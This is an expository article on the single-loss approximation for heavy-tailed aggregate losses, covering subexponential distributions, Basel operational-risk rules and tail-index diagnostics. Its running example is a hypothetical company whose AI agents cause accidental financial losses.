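# Single-loss approximation: why the largest event dominates aggregate losses under heavy tails

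## Annual loss as the number of events and the size of each

The single-loss approximation is a formula from insurance mathematics that estimates the chance that a year's total losses exceed some high level. It multiplies the expected number of loss events in the year by the chance that a given event exceeds that level by itself. The formula applies where one loss can be far larger than a typical one, as with fires, trading frauds and lawsuits. In these cases, an extreme annual total almost always includes one extreme event, and the year's other losses hardly matter.

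Banks began using the formula in the 2000s, when regulators started requiring them to hold capital against fraud, failed systems and clerical mistakes. The same mathematics applies to newer losses caused by AI agents. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks such as issuing refunds, editing a customer database or deploying code without a person approving each step. A company that runs many agents may have plenty of minor errors to count but very few severe ones, perhaps none so far. How much the company could lose in a bad year depends on how single events add up to the year's loss.

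### The frequency-severity model

Two random quantities make up the annual loss. The frequency, N, is the number of loss events in the year, and L is its expected value. The severity, X, is the size of the loss from one event, and m is its mean. The sum of the year's severities is the aggregate loss, S:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

with S = 0 in a year without events. Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR* (2005), a paper for bank risk managers, call this the standard loss distribution approach. They assume that the severities are independent of one another, that all of them come from the same distribution, and that the number of events is independent of their sizes.

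For a company with AI agents, independent severities mean that an expensive mishap in March doesn't change the likely size of the next one. A single severity distribution can cover a mixture of cheap and expensive errors, so the company can have some agents answering e-mail and others moving money, provided that the mix of work stays the same. The last assumption, that the number of losses is independent of their sizes, means that a busy year can have more losses than a quiet one, but they don't tend to be larger. Real companies will violate all of these assumptions to some degree. For instance, a faulty software update can cause the same mistake in hundreds of agents at once, so the resulting losses are not independent.

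If the mean severity is finite, the expected aggregate loss is L × m. Böcker and Klüppelberg do not require a finite mean, since some bank loss records fit distributions without one.

For the count, the usual choice is the Poisson distribution, under which

P(N = n) = e^(−L) Lⁿ / n!

The Poisson distribution is the natural model for the number of events when there are very many tasks, each has a small chance of going wrong, and one mishap does not cause another. If agents carry out a million tasks a year and fail expensively on one in ten thousand, the annual number of expensive failures would be roughly Poisson with a mean of 100. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so only the mean, L, has to be estimated.

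Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013), in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, name the binomial and negative binomial distributions as the other common choices. The negative binomial suits a company whose underlying error rate varies from year to year. It is a Poisson count with a random L, so its variance is larger than its mean. When severities are heavy-tailed, this extra variation matters little for the worst years, at least in the limit. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that only the expected count enters the result at very high levels.

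### A company with 100 mishaps a year

Suppose a hypothetical company's agents cause an average of 100 loss events a year. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, and the mean loss per event is $20,000. The company's expected annual loss is 100 × $20,000 = $2 million.

The annual number of events has a standard deviation of 10, the square root of 100. In about 19 years out of 20 the company will have between 80 and 120 events, and only about one year in a thousand will have more than 132. If every event cost $20,000, a year with 132 events would total $2.64 million, about a third above the expected loss. Variation in the number of events cannot by itself make this company's annual loss several times larger than usual, so a loss that large has to involve the sizes of the events.

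To compare bad years one needs a measure of how bad they are. The tail probability of a quantity is the chance that it exceeds a given level: P(X > x) for one loss, P(S > x) for the whole year. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss turns this round. It is the level q that the aggregate loss exceeds with probability 0.1%:

P(S > q) = 0.001

Statisticians call q the 99.9% quantile of S, and banks call it the value at risk at the 99.9% level. (If the distribution of S has jumps, q is the smallest value for which P(S ≤ q) is at least 0.999.) Although q is also known as the one-in-a-thousand-year loss, a company whose risks stayed the same for 1,000 years would exceed it once on average but have a 37% chance of never exceeding it. Two companies with the same q can also lose enormously different amounts in the years when they exceed it.

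Finding q exactly is laborious. One has to take every possible number of events, work out the distribution of the sum of that many losses, and weight the results by the Poisson probabilities:

P(S > x) = Σ P(N = n) × P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

For most severity distributions, the distribution of the total annual loss has no closed form. Analysts simulate many thousands of years or use numerical methods such as Panjer recursion (which builds up the distribution of the total step by step) and the fast Fourier transform. Böcker and Klüppelberg criticize these methods as a black box. To learn which input drives the result, the analyst has to change the inputs and run everything again.

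### Two ways to lose $5 million

Suppose the company's losses for some year come to $5 million, $3 million more than expected. That total could come from 158 events averaging about $31,600, in a year when events were both more frequent and more expensive than usual but none stood out. It could also come from an otherwise average year, with about $2 million in losses, plus one event that cost $3 million.

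Which of these histories is more likely depends on the shape of the severity distribution's far tail. The mean is of little help, because distributions with the same mean can have very different probabilities of a $3 million loss.

The exponential distribution is the standard example of a light tail. Its tail probability is

P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)

With m = $20,000, the chance that a loss exceeds a given amount falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every $20,000 added to that amount. The chance of a loss above $100,000 is 0.67%, and the chance of one above $1 million is about 2 in 10²², which is effectively zero.

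A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential function, including exponential functions with a far larger mean. (Some writers keep the term for distributions with infinite variance, which is a narrower class.) The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed. Under it the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

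P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Losses then vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. With σ = 1.5 and the same mean of $20,000, half of all losses are below about $6,500, and the large ones pull the mean up to three times that.

The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail still:

P(X > x) = (1 + x/c)^(−a)

Here c sets the scale in dollars and a, the tail index, sets how fast the tail falls. A smaller a means a heavier tail. The mean is c/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With c = $10,000 and a = 1.5, the mean is $10,000/0.5 = $20,000, as the example requires. Once x is well above c, multiplying x by ten divides the chance of a larger loss by about 32, whether x goes from $1 million to $10 million or from $10 million to $100 million. The variance is infinite because a is below 2.

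The three distributions give these chances for a single loss, each with a mean of $20,000:

| Loss above | Exponential | Lognormal (σ = 1.5) | Pareto (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 37% | 23% | 19% |
| $100,000 | 0.67% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| $1 million | 2 in 10²² | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 million | 7 in 10²¹⁸ | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 32,000 |

The exponential distribution has the highest chance of a loss above $20,000 and by far the lowest chance of one above $1 million. The lognormal and the Pareto give similar chances up to $100,000 and differ only above that, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice. With 100 events a year, the company would see a loss above $1 million about once in ten years under the Pareto and once in 25 years under the lognormal. In either case, five years of records would more likely than not contain no such loss.

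If a mishap has already cost $1 million and bills are still arriving, the expected further cost under the exponential distribution is $20,000, the same as before the first bill came. Under the Pareto distribution, it is about $2 million.

With exponential severities, the chance of a $5 million year is about 1 in 10¹⁶. Such a year would almost certainly result from many losses adding up, most likely 158 events averaging $31,600. A single loss above $3 million during the year is less likely than the $5 million year itself by a factor of more than 10⁴⁶. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss for this version of the company is about $2.96 million, less than 50% above the expected loss.

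With Pareto severities, a loss above $3 million occurs in about one year in 53. A company might well see an annual total of $5 million within a working lifetime, most likely because of a single huge loss. For a wide class of heavy-tailed distributions, a theorem makes this exact in the limit as the total grows.

A tail index of 1.5 is an assumption, but bank losses have had similar tails. Böcker and Klüppelberg cite Marco Moscadelli's study of losses that the Basel Committee, the international standard-setter for bank supervision, collected from banks for the financial year 2001. Moscadelli estimated tail indices between about 0.7 and 1.7. The variance is infinite across that range, and the mean is also infinite towards the bottom of it. The example is near the lighter-tailed end of his estimates, though losses from AI agents may have different tails.

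### From Lundberg to Basel

Insurers used this model long before banks did. Böcker and Klüppelberg trace it to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg, whose 1903 work treated an insurer's claims as random amounts arriving at random times. An insurer needs to know how likely its claims are to exhaust its funds, which is much the same problem as estimating the one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

Banks came to this model through regulation. Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in 2004, added operational risk to the risks banks must hold capital against. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems or from outside events, including legal costs. Supervisors had some large cases in mind, such as Barings, a British merchant bank that went bankrupt in February 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid his losing positions. Böcker and Klüppelberg put the loss at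 £625 million, and Peters and colleagues put it at £1.3 billion. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in a single event in 2008, as the new rules were coming into use.

Under Basel II a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, calculate the charge from its own model. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the rules for such models, let the bank choose the distributions. The model had to capture severe tail losses and meet a standard comparable to a one-year horizon and the 99.9th percentile, which is the one-in-a-thousand-year loss. The rules also warn that where losses are heavy-tailed and a business has seen only a few of them, an estimate of that percentile from loss records alone may be unreliable and may have to rely more on expert scenarios. This warning applies well outside banking.

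This demand led banks to use the single-loss approximation, which should work best at such a high percentile. In 2005, Böcker and Klüppelberg turned the older actuarial result into a closed formula for that percentile. The formula needs only the expected number of events and the tail of the severity distribution.

The international rules stopped allowing banks' own models for this charge on 1 January 2023. On 7 December 2017, the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) announced that a revised standardised approach would replace them from 1 January 2022. Stefan Ingves, then the Committee's chairman, said the reforms as a whole would reduce excessive variability in how banks measured their risks. In March 2020, during the pandemic, the Committee's oversight body delayed the start by a year, according to the Bank for International Settlements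 (BIS), which hosts the Committee.

Basel standards are not binding until national authorities adopt them, so their start dates vary. By October 2025, the revised operational risk standard was in effect in around 80% of the Committee's 27 member jurisdictions, according to the BIS. The European Union's version of the final Basel III rules has applied generally since 1 January 2025, as JD Supra's *Prudential Regulation in 2026* notes. In the United States, the largest banks were still calculating operational risk under the old advanced approaches in 2026, according to *Capital Recalibration*, an overview by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, which would replace those approaches with a standardised charge, and asked for comments by 18 June.

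The replacement does not estimate the tail. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the charge starts with a measure of the bank's business volume from its financial statements. For all but the smallest banks, a multiplier then adjusts the charge based on the bank's average annual losses over the previous ten years, though national supervisors may choose not to apply the multiplier. A heavy tail therefore does not raise the charge for a bank that has not yet had a huge loss.

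## Why one loss accounts for the tail

The example company's $5 million year most likely includes one huge loss if severities are Pareto, but not if they are exponential. To tell the two cases apart in general, probabilists compare the chance that a sum of losses exceeds a high level with the chance that the largest loss exceeds it.

### Subexponential distributions

Take n independent losses from the same severity distribution. The distribution is subexponential if

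P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x) → 1 as x → ∞

for n = 2 or any larger n. Losses are positive, so the sum is never smaller than the largest loss, and the ratio can't fall below 1. A ratio of 1.05 would mean that in about 95% of the cases where the sum exceeds x, one of the losses exceeds x by itself. For a subexponential distribution this share rises to 100% as x grows.

Chistyakov, who introduced the class in 1964 while studying branching processes (models of populations that reproduce at random), compared the sum with a single loss instead:

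P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(X > x) → n

Both definitions pick out the same distributions, because if one loss exceeds x with probability p, at least one of n losses does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when p is small. Chistyakov also proved that a distribution that meets the definition for two losses meets it for any number, as Goldie and Klüppelberg recount in *Subexponential Distributions*. Embrechts and Goldie defined the class through the maximum in *On closure and factorization properties of subexponential and related distributions*. Lehtomaa (2018), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, gives an equivalent condition on two losses: when their sum exceeds a very high level, the chance that a particular one of them exceeds that level by itself is close to one half.

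Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, but a few heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential. Denisov, Foss and Korshunov (2008) note in *Asymptotics of randomly stopped sums in the presence of heavy tails* that if Chistyakov's ratio for two heavy-tailed losses converges, its limit must be 2. The exceptions are therefore distributions for which the ratio does not converge, and mathematicians have had to construct them as counterexamples. The Pareto and the lognormal are both subexponential.

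### Two losses

Two losses are enough to show the mechanism. With the Pareto severity from the example, where c = $10,000 and a = 1.5, two losses can add up to more than $10 million (1,000 times c) in different ways. One of them can exceed $10 million by itself, which has a chance of about 2 × 1,001^(−1.5), or 1 in 16,000. Or each can exceed $5 million, which has a chance of (501^(−1.5))², or 1 in 126 million. The first is about 7,900 times as likely as the second.

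This comparison leaves out combinations such as $9.9 million plus $200,000, where one loss falls just short and the other makes up the difference. These combinations make the sum of the two losses exceed $10 million only 0.3% more often than the larger loss does.

Goldie and Klüppelberg prove that for power-law tails this excess disappears as the level rises. They split the event at x/2. If the sum exceeds x, then either both losses exceed x/2, or one of them is at most x/2 and the other supplies the rest:

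P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = 2 P(X₁ ≤ x/2, X₁ + X₂ > x) + P(X > x/2)²

Halving a high level x multiplies the tail probability by about 2^a, which is 2.8 when a is 1.5. In that case the squared term, P(X > x/2)², is about 8 × P(X > x)². Dividing every term by P(X > x) reduces this one to about 8 × P(X > x), which goes to zero as x grows.

That leaves the cases with one smaller loss, of size y. The larger loss then has to exceed x − y instead of x, so the quantity that matters is

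P(X > x − y) / P(X > x)

averaged over the possible values of y up to x/2. For any fixed y the ratio tends to 1. For example, a smaller loss of $20,000 lowers the hurdle from $10 million to $9.98 million, and this raises the chance of clearing it by 0.3%. Larger values of y raise the chance by more, but y is at most x/2, so the ratio can't go much above 2.8. Large values of y are also rare, so they can't upset the average.

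This last step is called dominated convergence. If each quantity in an average tends to a limit, and a bound with a finite average holds for all of them at every x, then the average tends to the average of the limits. Here that average is 1. The factor of 2 in front is there because either loss can be the larger, so the whole expression tends to 2, as Chistyakov's definition requires.

Exponential losses behave quite differently. For two of them, each with a mean of 1,

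P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = (1 + x)e^(−x)

while the larger one exceeds x with probability close to 2e^(−x). At x = 20 the sum exceeds the level 10.5 times as often as the larger loss does. In more than 90% of the cases where the sum exceeds 20, neither loss gets there alone. The ratio also grows with the level:

| Level, in multiples of the mean loss | Exponential: sum's tail ÷ maximum's tail | Pareto (a = 1.5): sum's tail ÷ maximum's tail |
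|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 1.03 |
| 500 | 250.5 | 1.003 |

With an exponential tail, lowering the threshold by one mean loss makes a loss 2.7 times as likely to exceed it, however high the threshold is. The smaller loss therefore always affects the probability of a large total.

One loss can dominate even without a power law. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability e^(−R(x)), so that a larger R means a rarer loss. Two independent losses then both exceed x/2 with probability e^(−2R(x/2)). Under the exponential distribution, R(x) and 2R(x/2) are equal. Under a Weibull distribution with R(x) = √x, R(100) is 10, while 2R(50) is 14.1. It is therefore about 126 times as likely that one of the two losses exceeds 100 as that both exceed 50, even though this distribution has a finite mean, variance and higher moments. The single loss dominates because R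 grows less than in proportion to x.

Lehtomaa studies the same question by fixing the exact total of two losses and examining how it is divided between them. For power-law, lognormal and Weibull-type densities like the one above, one loss makes up nearly all of a large total. If R grows faster than linearly in x, the two losses tend to be equal. For the exponential distribution, which lies on the boundary between these cases, every division of the total is equally likely.

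One loss can make up nearly all of a large total even when the tail is lighter than an exponential one. Lehtomaa shows this for a density proportional to e^(−x−√x), which is not subexponential. The sum of two such losses exceeds a high level about 4.4 times as often as the larger loss does, because the tail falls so quickly that adding even an ordinary loss greatly raises the chance of passing the level. The single-loss approximation therefore requires both a dominant loss and a tail flat enough that adding an ordinary loss barely changes that chance.

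### From two losses to any fixed number

For n losses from a subexponential distribution,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ~ n × P(X > x)

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows. Each loss has its own small chance of exceeding x. The chance that two of them do so in the same year is negligible by comparison, so the chances simply add.

Tails also add when the losses have different distributions, if the tails are comparable. Goldie and Klüppelberg state that if two independent losses have tails c₁ and c₂ times the same subexponential tail, the tail of their sum is c₁ + c₂ times that tail. One of the constants may be zero. Suppose a company has agents that answer e-mail, with exponential losses, and agents that move money, with Pareto losses. The e-mail agents add to the expected annual loss, but they have no effect on the tail at very high levels.

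The result also holds for some dependent losses. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) extends it to losses that become independent only once some shared influence is known, under further conditions on how their tails depend on that influence. For instance, two agents might both make costlier mistakes in a year of volatile prices, without either mistake causing the other.

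### A random number of losses

In a real year the number of losses is random. Dividing the exact formula for P(S > x), which conditions on N, by P(X > x) gives

P(S > x) / P(X > x) = Σ P(N = n) × [P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(X > x)]

As x grows, the ratio in square brackets tends to n. If taking the limit inside the sum is valid, the right-hand side becomes Σ n × P(N = n), which is the expected number of events, L.

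Taking the limit inside the sum needs justification because the sum has infinitely many terms. The estimate for n losses is accurate only above a level that depends on n, as *Kesten's bound for sub-exponential densities on the real line* (2017) points out for the corresponding densities. With exactly 100 Pareto losses from the example, the total exceeds $2 million about 30% of the time, but 100 × P(X > $2 million) is only 3.5%. The expected total for 100 losses is $2 million, so the total can exceed that amount without any single large loss. However high x is, some n is large enough to make x an ordinary total.

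The mathematician Harry Kesten found a bound that deals with all these cases at once. For any subexponential severity and any ε above 0, there is a constant K such that

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≤ K(1 + ε)ⁿ × P(X > x)

for every n and every x. The bound is crude, since it grows exponentially in n while the true ratio eventually settles at n. But it holds at all levels.

The proof adds one loss at a time. Let Aₙ be the highest value that the ratio P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(X > x) reaches at any x. When another loss joins the sum, either this new loss exceeds x by itself, which adds 1 to the ratio, or it is at most x and the other n losses have to supply the rest. The ratio for those n losses is at most Aₙ. The two-loss result then shows that, above some level T, the contribution from these cases is at most (1 + ε)Aₙ. Below T, the ratio is at most 1/P(X > T), because no probability exceeds 1. Together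 these give

Aₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ε)Aₙ + 1 + 1/P(X > T)

This is how a savings account grows with interest at rate ε and a fixed deposit each period. Its balance never exceeds K(1 + ε)ⁿ for some constant K. A smaller ε generally requires a higher T, and so a larger K.

With Kesten's bound in hand, each term of the sum over n is at most K(1 + ε)ⁿ × P(N = n), whatever x is. The total of these bounds is K times the mean of (1 + ε)^N. If this mean is finite for some ε above 0, dominated convergence applies again, the limit can go inside the sum, and the single-loss approximation follows:

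P(S > x) ~ L × P(X > x)

The condition on N makes very large event counts sufficiently rare. Without it, an extreme annual total could be about as likely to come from an enormous number of ordinary losses as from one huge loss. For a Poisson count with mean L, the mean of (1 + ε)^N is e^(Lε), which is always finite. With L = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is about 2.7. A negative binomial count also meets the condition if ε is small enough. Denisov and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for common severities with a finite mean, including the Pareto with a above 1 and the lognormal. Under this condition, the tail of cN must be negligible next to the tail of X for some constant c above the mean loss.

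Embrechts, Goldie and Veraverbeke proved the Poisson case in 1979. Embrechts and Goldie describe that paper as dealing with infinitely divisible distributions. A quantity with such a distribution can be split into any number of independent parts that all have the same distribution. The total loss in a Poisson year is an example, since the year can be divided into any number of equal periods. The version for more general counts, with the condition on (1 + ε)^N, is a theorem in the 1997 textbook *Modelling Extremal Events* by Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch. Böcker and Klüppelberg took it from there.

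The theorem has a converse. Denisov and colleagues note that if the single-loss approximation holds for an independent count that is always at least two, the severity distribution must be subexponential. A company therefore can't make the approximation hold for light-tailed losses by choosing a different distribution for the count.

For the example company, the approximation gives a chance of 100 × 1/31,670, or 0.32%, that a year's losses total more than $10 million, about one year in 317. The chance that the year includes at least one loss above $10 million is almost exactly the same, 1 − e^(−0.0032). The true chance of a $10 million year must be at least this high, because any year with such a loss has a total above $10 million. It is noticeably higher because the other losses usually add about $2 million, which the approximation leaves out. For this reason, Peters and colleagues warn that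 the approximation may be inaccurate at levels that are not extreme enough.

Under the same conditions, the annual total S is also subexponential. If a company's risks stay the same and its years are independent, a decade with an extreme total most likely has one extreme year, and that year most likely has one extreme event.

When a company tracks several quantities at once, such as dollars lost and customer records exposed, more than one event may account for an extreme total. For a single quantity with a Weibull-type tail, mathematicians have understood the role of one large event since the 1960s. Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel (2026), in *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables*, extend the theory to k quantities and find that when a total is extreme in all k, typically at most k events are responsible. A year with extreme financial losses and an extreme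 number of exposed records might therefore come from one disaster that did both kinds of damage, or from two separate disasters. Which is more likely depends on how the two kinds of damage are related within a single event.

### Ordinary years

The theorem applies only to years with totals far outside the usual range, because it keeps the expected number of events fixed and lets the level x go to infinity. It does not imply that one loss makes up most of the total in every year. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019) make the same distinction between typical and extreme outcomes for physical processes in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*. When the tail index is above 2, typical values of a sum of many independent terms approximately follow a normal distribution, as the central limit theorem predicts, but the far tail still follows the largest term.

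In ordinary years, the largest loss makes up a smaller share of the total as the number of losses grows. G. L. O'Brien proved in 1980 that this share tends to zero if and only if the mean loss is finite. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) cites this among several results on how much the maximum contributes to a sum.

How fast the share shrinks depends on the tail index. The table below uses the example's Pareto severity with different numbers of events. The last column is the median largest loss divided by the expected annual total.

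| Expected events a year | Median largest loss | Expected annual total | Largest loss relative to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $265,000 | $2 million | 13% |
| 10,000 | $5.9 million | $200 million | 3% |
| 1 million | $128 million | $20 billion | 0.6% |

With a tail index of 1.5, the largest loss grows roughly as the number of events to the power 2/3, while the total grows in proportion to the number of events. Cutting the largest loss's share of the total by a factor of ten therefore takes a thousand times as many events. At 100 events a year, the largest loss is still a noticeable part of the total, though the other losses together add up to far more.

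In a year above $10 million, the other losses still come to about $2 million, so the largest one has to be above roughly $8 million. The median size of a largest loss above that level is $12.7 million, or about 86% of a total of $14.7 million. A company's worst years can therefore come from single events even if its largest loss is usually about an eighth of the annual total. To reduce its costs in a typical year, the company has to deal with the many smaller losses, but doing so may do little for its worst years.

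Even among ordinary years, the largest loss has a lot to do with why one year is more expensive than another. Nguyen cites a 1981 result by Bingham and Teugels that, for tail indices between 1 and 2, the total minus the expected cost of all but one of the losses stays comparable in size to the largest loss, however many losses there are. The gap between the example company's actual and expected annual totals is therefore typically on the scale of its largest loss.

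When the tail index is below 1, the mean loss is infinite and the largest loss keeps a substantial share of the total in ordinary years too. The expected ratio of the sum to the maximum then has a simple limit as the number of losses grows:

E[(X₁ + … + Xₙ) / max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] → 1/(1 − a)

This result goes back to Darling's *The influence of the maximum term* (1952). Nguyen credits Bingham and Teugels with showing that the limit holds only for tails of this kind.

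The formula comes from counting the other losses by their size relative to the largest. When n is large, the expected number of other losses that are at least a fraction t of the largest is t^(−a) − 1. With a = 0.5, for example, one expects about 0.4 other losses at least half as large as the largest, and about 2.2 at least a tenth as large. Adding up the sizes of all the other losses, measured in units of the largest, gives

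a ∫ t^(−a) dt, from t = 0 to 1, = a/(1 − a)

The largest loss adds 1, which brings the total to 1/(1 − a). When a is 1 or more, the integral is infinite, and the many small losses together far exceed the largest one.

At a = 0.5 the total is on average twice the largest loss, and at a = 0.9 it is ten times the largest. In each case, the largest loss makes up on average at least 1 − a of the total. Moscadelli's estimates for banks lie on both sides of a = 1. At the lowest, about 0.7, the largest loss would make up at least 30% of the total on average, even with a very large number of losses. At the highest, its share would shrink towards zero as the number of losses grew.

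## Testing whether the losses are heavy-tailed

The single-loss approximation holds in the limit of ever larger losses, but a company has only the losses it has recorded so far. It can check whether the larger ones look more like draws from a Pareto or lognormal distribution than from an exponential one. It cannot prove that the severity distribution is subexponential, because the definition concerns levels above every recorded loss. Suppose the example company has five years of records, with about 500 losses.

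### A log-log plot of the tail

The simplest check is a graph. Rank the n losses from largest to smallest, so that a share k/n of them is at least as large as the kth largest. Plot that share against the size of the loss, with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the tail follows a power law, P(X > x) ≈ Cx^(−a) for some constant C, then

ln P(X > x) ≈ ln C − a ln x

and the points fall along a straight line with slope −a. Exponential losses give a curve that plunges. Lognormal losses also give a curve, but it bends so gradually that a short stretch of it looks straight.

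Even a true power law may plot as a straight line only at large losses. The slope for the example's Pareto severity is −0.75 at $10,000, −1.36 at $100,000 and −1.49 at $1 million. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) applies this check to insurance losses and finds an approximately straight line only in the upper tail.

The upper tail also has the fewest points. The largest of 500 losses is plotted at a height of 1/500, whatever its size. Under the example's Pareto distribution, the largest loss has a 90% chance of being between about $290,000 and $4.6 million. Chance alone can therefore move the last point on the graph sideways by a factor of more than 15, and a line drawn by eye tends to follow that point.

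### The mean-excess plot

The mean excess at a threshold u is the average amount by which losses above u exceed it:

e(u) = E[X − u | X > u]

Subtracting u from each loss above u and averaging the results gives an estimate of the mean excess, e(u). Analysts repeat this for many thresholds and plot e(u) against u.

For exponential losses, the plot is flat at the mean loss, which is $20,000 in the example. For Pareto losses with a finite mean, the plot is a rising straight line, e(u) = (c + u)/(a − 1). When a = 1.5, raising the threshold by one dollar raises the mean excess by two dollars. If a is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, although the average of any sample is still finite. The lognormal plot also rises, but less and less steeply.

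*Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) uses this plot on losses from tornadoes in the United States between 2016 and 2023, and finds that it rises overall. The losses also pass a goodness-of-fit test for the generalized Pareto distribution, a family that includes the example's Pareto severity, with a p-value of 0.902. This family is the usual model for losses above a high threshold because, by a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution under broad conditions. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010) apply the theorem to bank losses in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*. A high p-value means only that the data are consistent with the model, and they may also be consistent with a lognormal.

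A single outlier can make the mean excess plot rise even when the other losses are not heavy-tailed. In a sample of 500 exponential losses with a mean of $20,000, plus one loss of $1 million, the mean excess rises from about $22,000 at a threshold of zero to about $109,000 at $80,000, because fewer ordinary losses remain to average with the outlier. The far end of the plot is also uninformative. As the threshold approaches the largest loss, only that loss remains above it, and the mean excess falls to zero for any distribution.

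### The Hill estimate

The Hill estimate turns the slope of the log-log plot into a number. If losses above u follow an exact power law with tail index a, then ln(X/u) for those losses has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. Averaging these logarithms over the k largest losses, with u set at the next largest, gives

1/â = (1/k) × Σ ln(Xᵢ/u), summed over the k largest losses

where â is the estimate of a. Many papers on extreme values report 1/a instead and call that the tail index, so a larger number in one paper can mean a heavier tail and in another a lighter one.

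The standard error of â is about a/√k. If the true tail index is 1.5, an estimate from the 50 largest losses has a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 1.9. If the true index is 1.2, the estimate needs about 140 tail losses before its range typically excludes 1, the point at which the mean becomes infinite.

Going further down the list increases k but brings in losses that do not follow the power law. With unlimited data from the example's Pareto severity, whose true tail index is 1.5, the Hill estimate would be 1.42 from the losses above $100,000, 1.19 from those above $20,000 and 1.01 from those above $10,000. A company that used the losses above $10,000, about the largest third, would conclude that its mean loss was barely finite. *Nelson-Aalen kernel estimator to the tail index of right censored Pareto-type data* (2025) shows both problems in real insurance losses. Two related estimates of 1/a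 drift upwards as more losses are included, and one of them fluctuates when few are used.

When a loss reaches the policy limit, the insurer records the limit, though the actual loss may be much larger. Unless the estimate corrects for these capped claims, they make the tail look lighter than it is. *Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (2025) makes this correction when estimating the tail from the 73 largest claims in a data set.

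### The largest loss as a share of the total

The last check follows the ratio of the largest loss to the total as losses arrive:

Rₙ = max(X₁, …, Xₙ) / (X₁ + … + Xₙ)

By O'Brien's theorem, the ratio of the largest loss to the sum of all losses approaches zero as the record grows only if the mean loss is finite. If the mean is infinite, the ratio keeps jumping back up, however long the record. Computing the same ratio with squared losses tests whether the variance is finite.

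The ratio changes slowly in the cases where it matters most. At a tail index of 1.1, where the mean is finite, a tenfold increase in the number of losses lowers the typical ratio by only about 19%. A record without a huge loss is also falsely reassuring, because the ratio falls smoothly until one occurs. If the example company's 500 losses total $10 million, a single further loss of $5 million raises the ratio from perhaps 8% to 33%.

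The version with squares can mislead in the other direction, by making a finite variance look infinite. If the largest of 500 losses were at its median size, the ratio would be about 26% under the lognormal, whose variance is finite, and about 39% under the example's Pareto severity, whose variance is infinite.

### What 500 losses can settle

The table gives the value of each check for the example's three severity distributions. All rows except the last assume unlimited data. The last row is the median of the largest of 500 losses, divided by the expected total of all 500.

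| Check | Exponential | Lognormal (σ = 1.5) | Pareto (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-log slope at $100,000 | −5 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Log-log slope at $1 million | −50 | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| Mean excess at $100,000 | $20,000 | $119,000 | $220,000 |
| Mean excess at $1 million | $20,000 | $609,000 | $2.02 million |
| Hill estimate, losses above $100,000 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Largest loss relative to total, 500 losses | 1.3% | 6% | 8% |

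Five years of records would be enough to reject the exponential distribution, but not to distinguish the lognormal from the Pareto. The company would have about 17 losses above $100,000 under the lognormal and 14 under the Pareto, so its Hill estimate would have a standard error of about 0.4, larger than the gap between 1.7 and 1.4. The two distributions become clearly different around $1 million, a loss size that most five-year records don't reach.

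Both distributions are subexponential, so the single-loss approximation applies to either. But its results differ greatly between the two, because a loss above $10 million is more than 60 times as likely under the Pareto. Showing that the approximation applies is therefore much easier than estimating the tail probability it requires.

### Bank losses

The largest body of evidence comes from banks. Moscadelli's *The modelling of operational risk* uses more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, according to *Bank of Italy official posts op risk paper*, a news report of the time. His tail indices range from about 0.7 to 1.2 across business lines, far lower than a light-tailed distribution would produce.

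An infinite mean in some business lines is less certain. Horbenko and colleagues cite evidence that individual banks' losses have a finite mean and an infinite variance, which corresponds to a tail index between 1 and 2. The infinite means appear in pooled data. A pooled sample has the heaviest tail of any bank in it, so an estimate from the pool can be too pessimistic for most of the banks.

Reporting thresholds also affect which losses appear in the data. Banks typically record their own losses of about €10,000 or more, but the threshold is €20,000 in one industry consortium's database and $1 million in a database of publicly reported losses. Horbenko and colleagues point out that these external samples contain a disproportionate number of very large losses. A fixed threshold doesn't distort a Hill estimate that uses only losses above it, but it would badly distort an estimate of the whole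 distribution.

A few losses can determine the result even in a large sample. Among 5,000 losses, only five lie above the 99.9th percentile, and Horbenko and colleagues note that five freak events would be enough to make an estimate of that percentile meaningless. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether a trading fraud that cost billions was a freak event or the kind of loss that will happen again.

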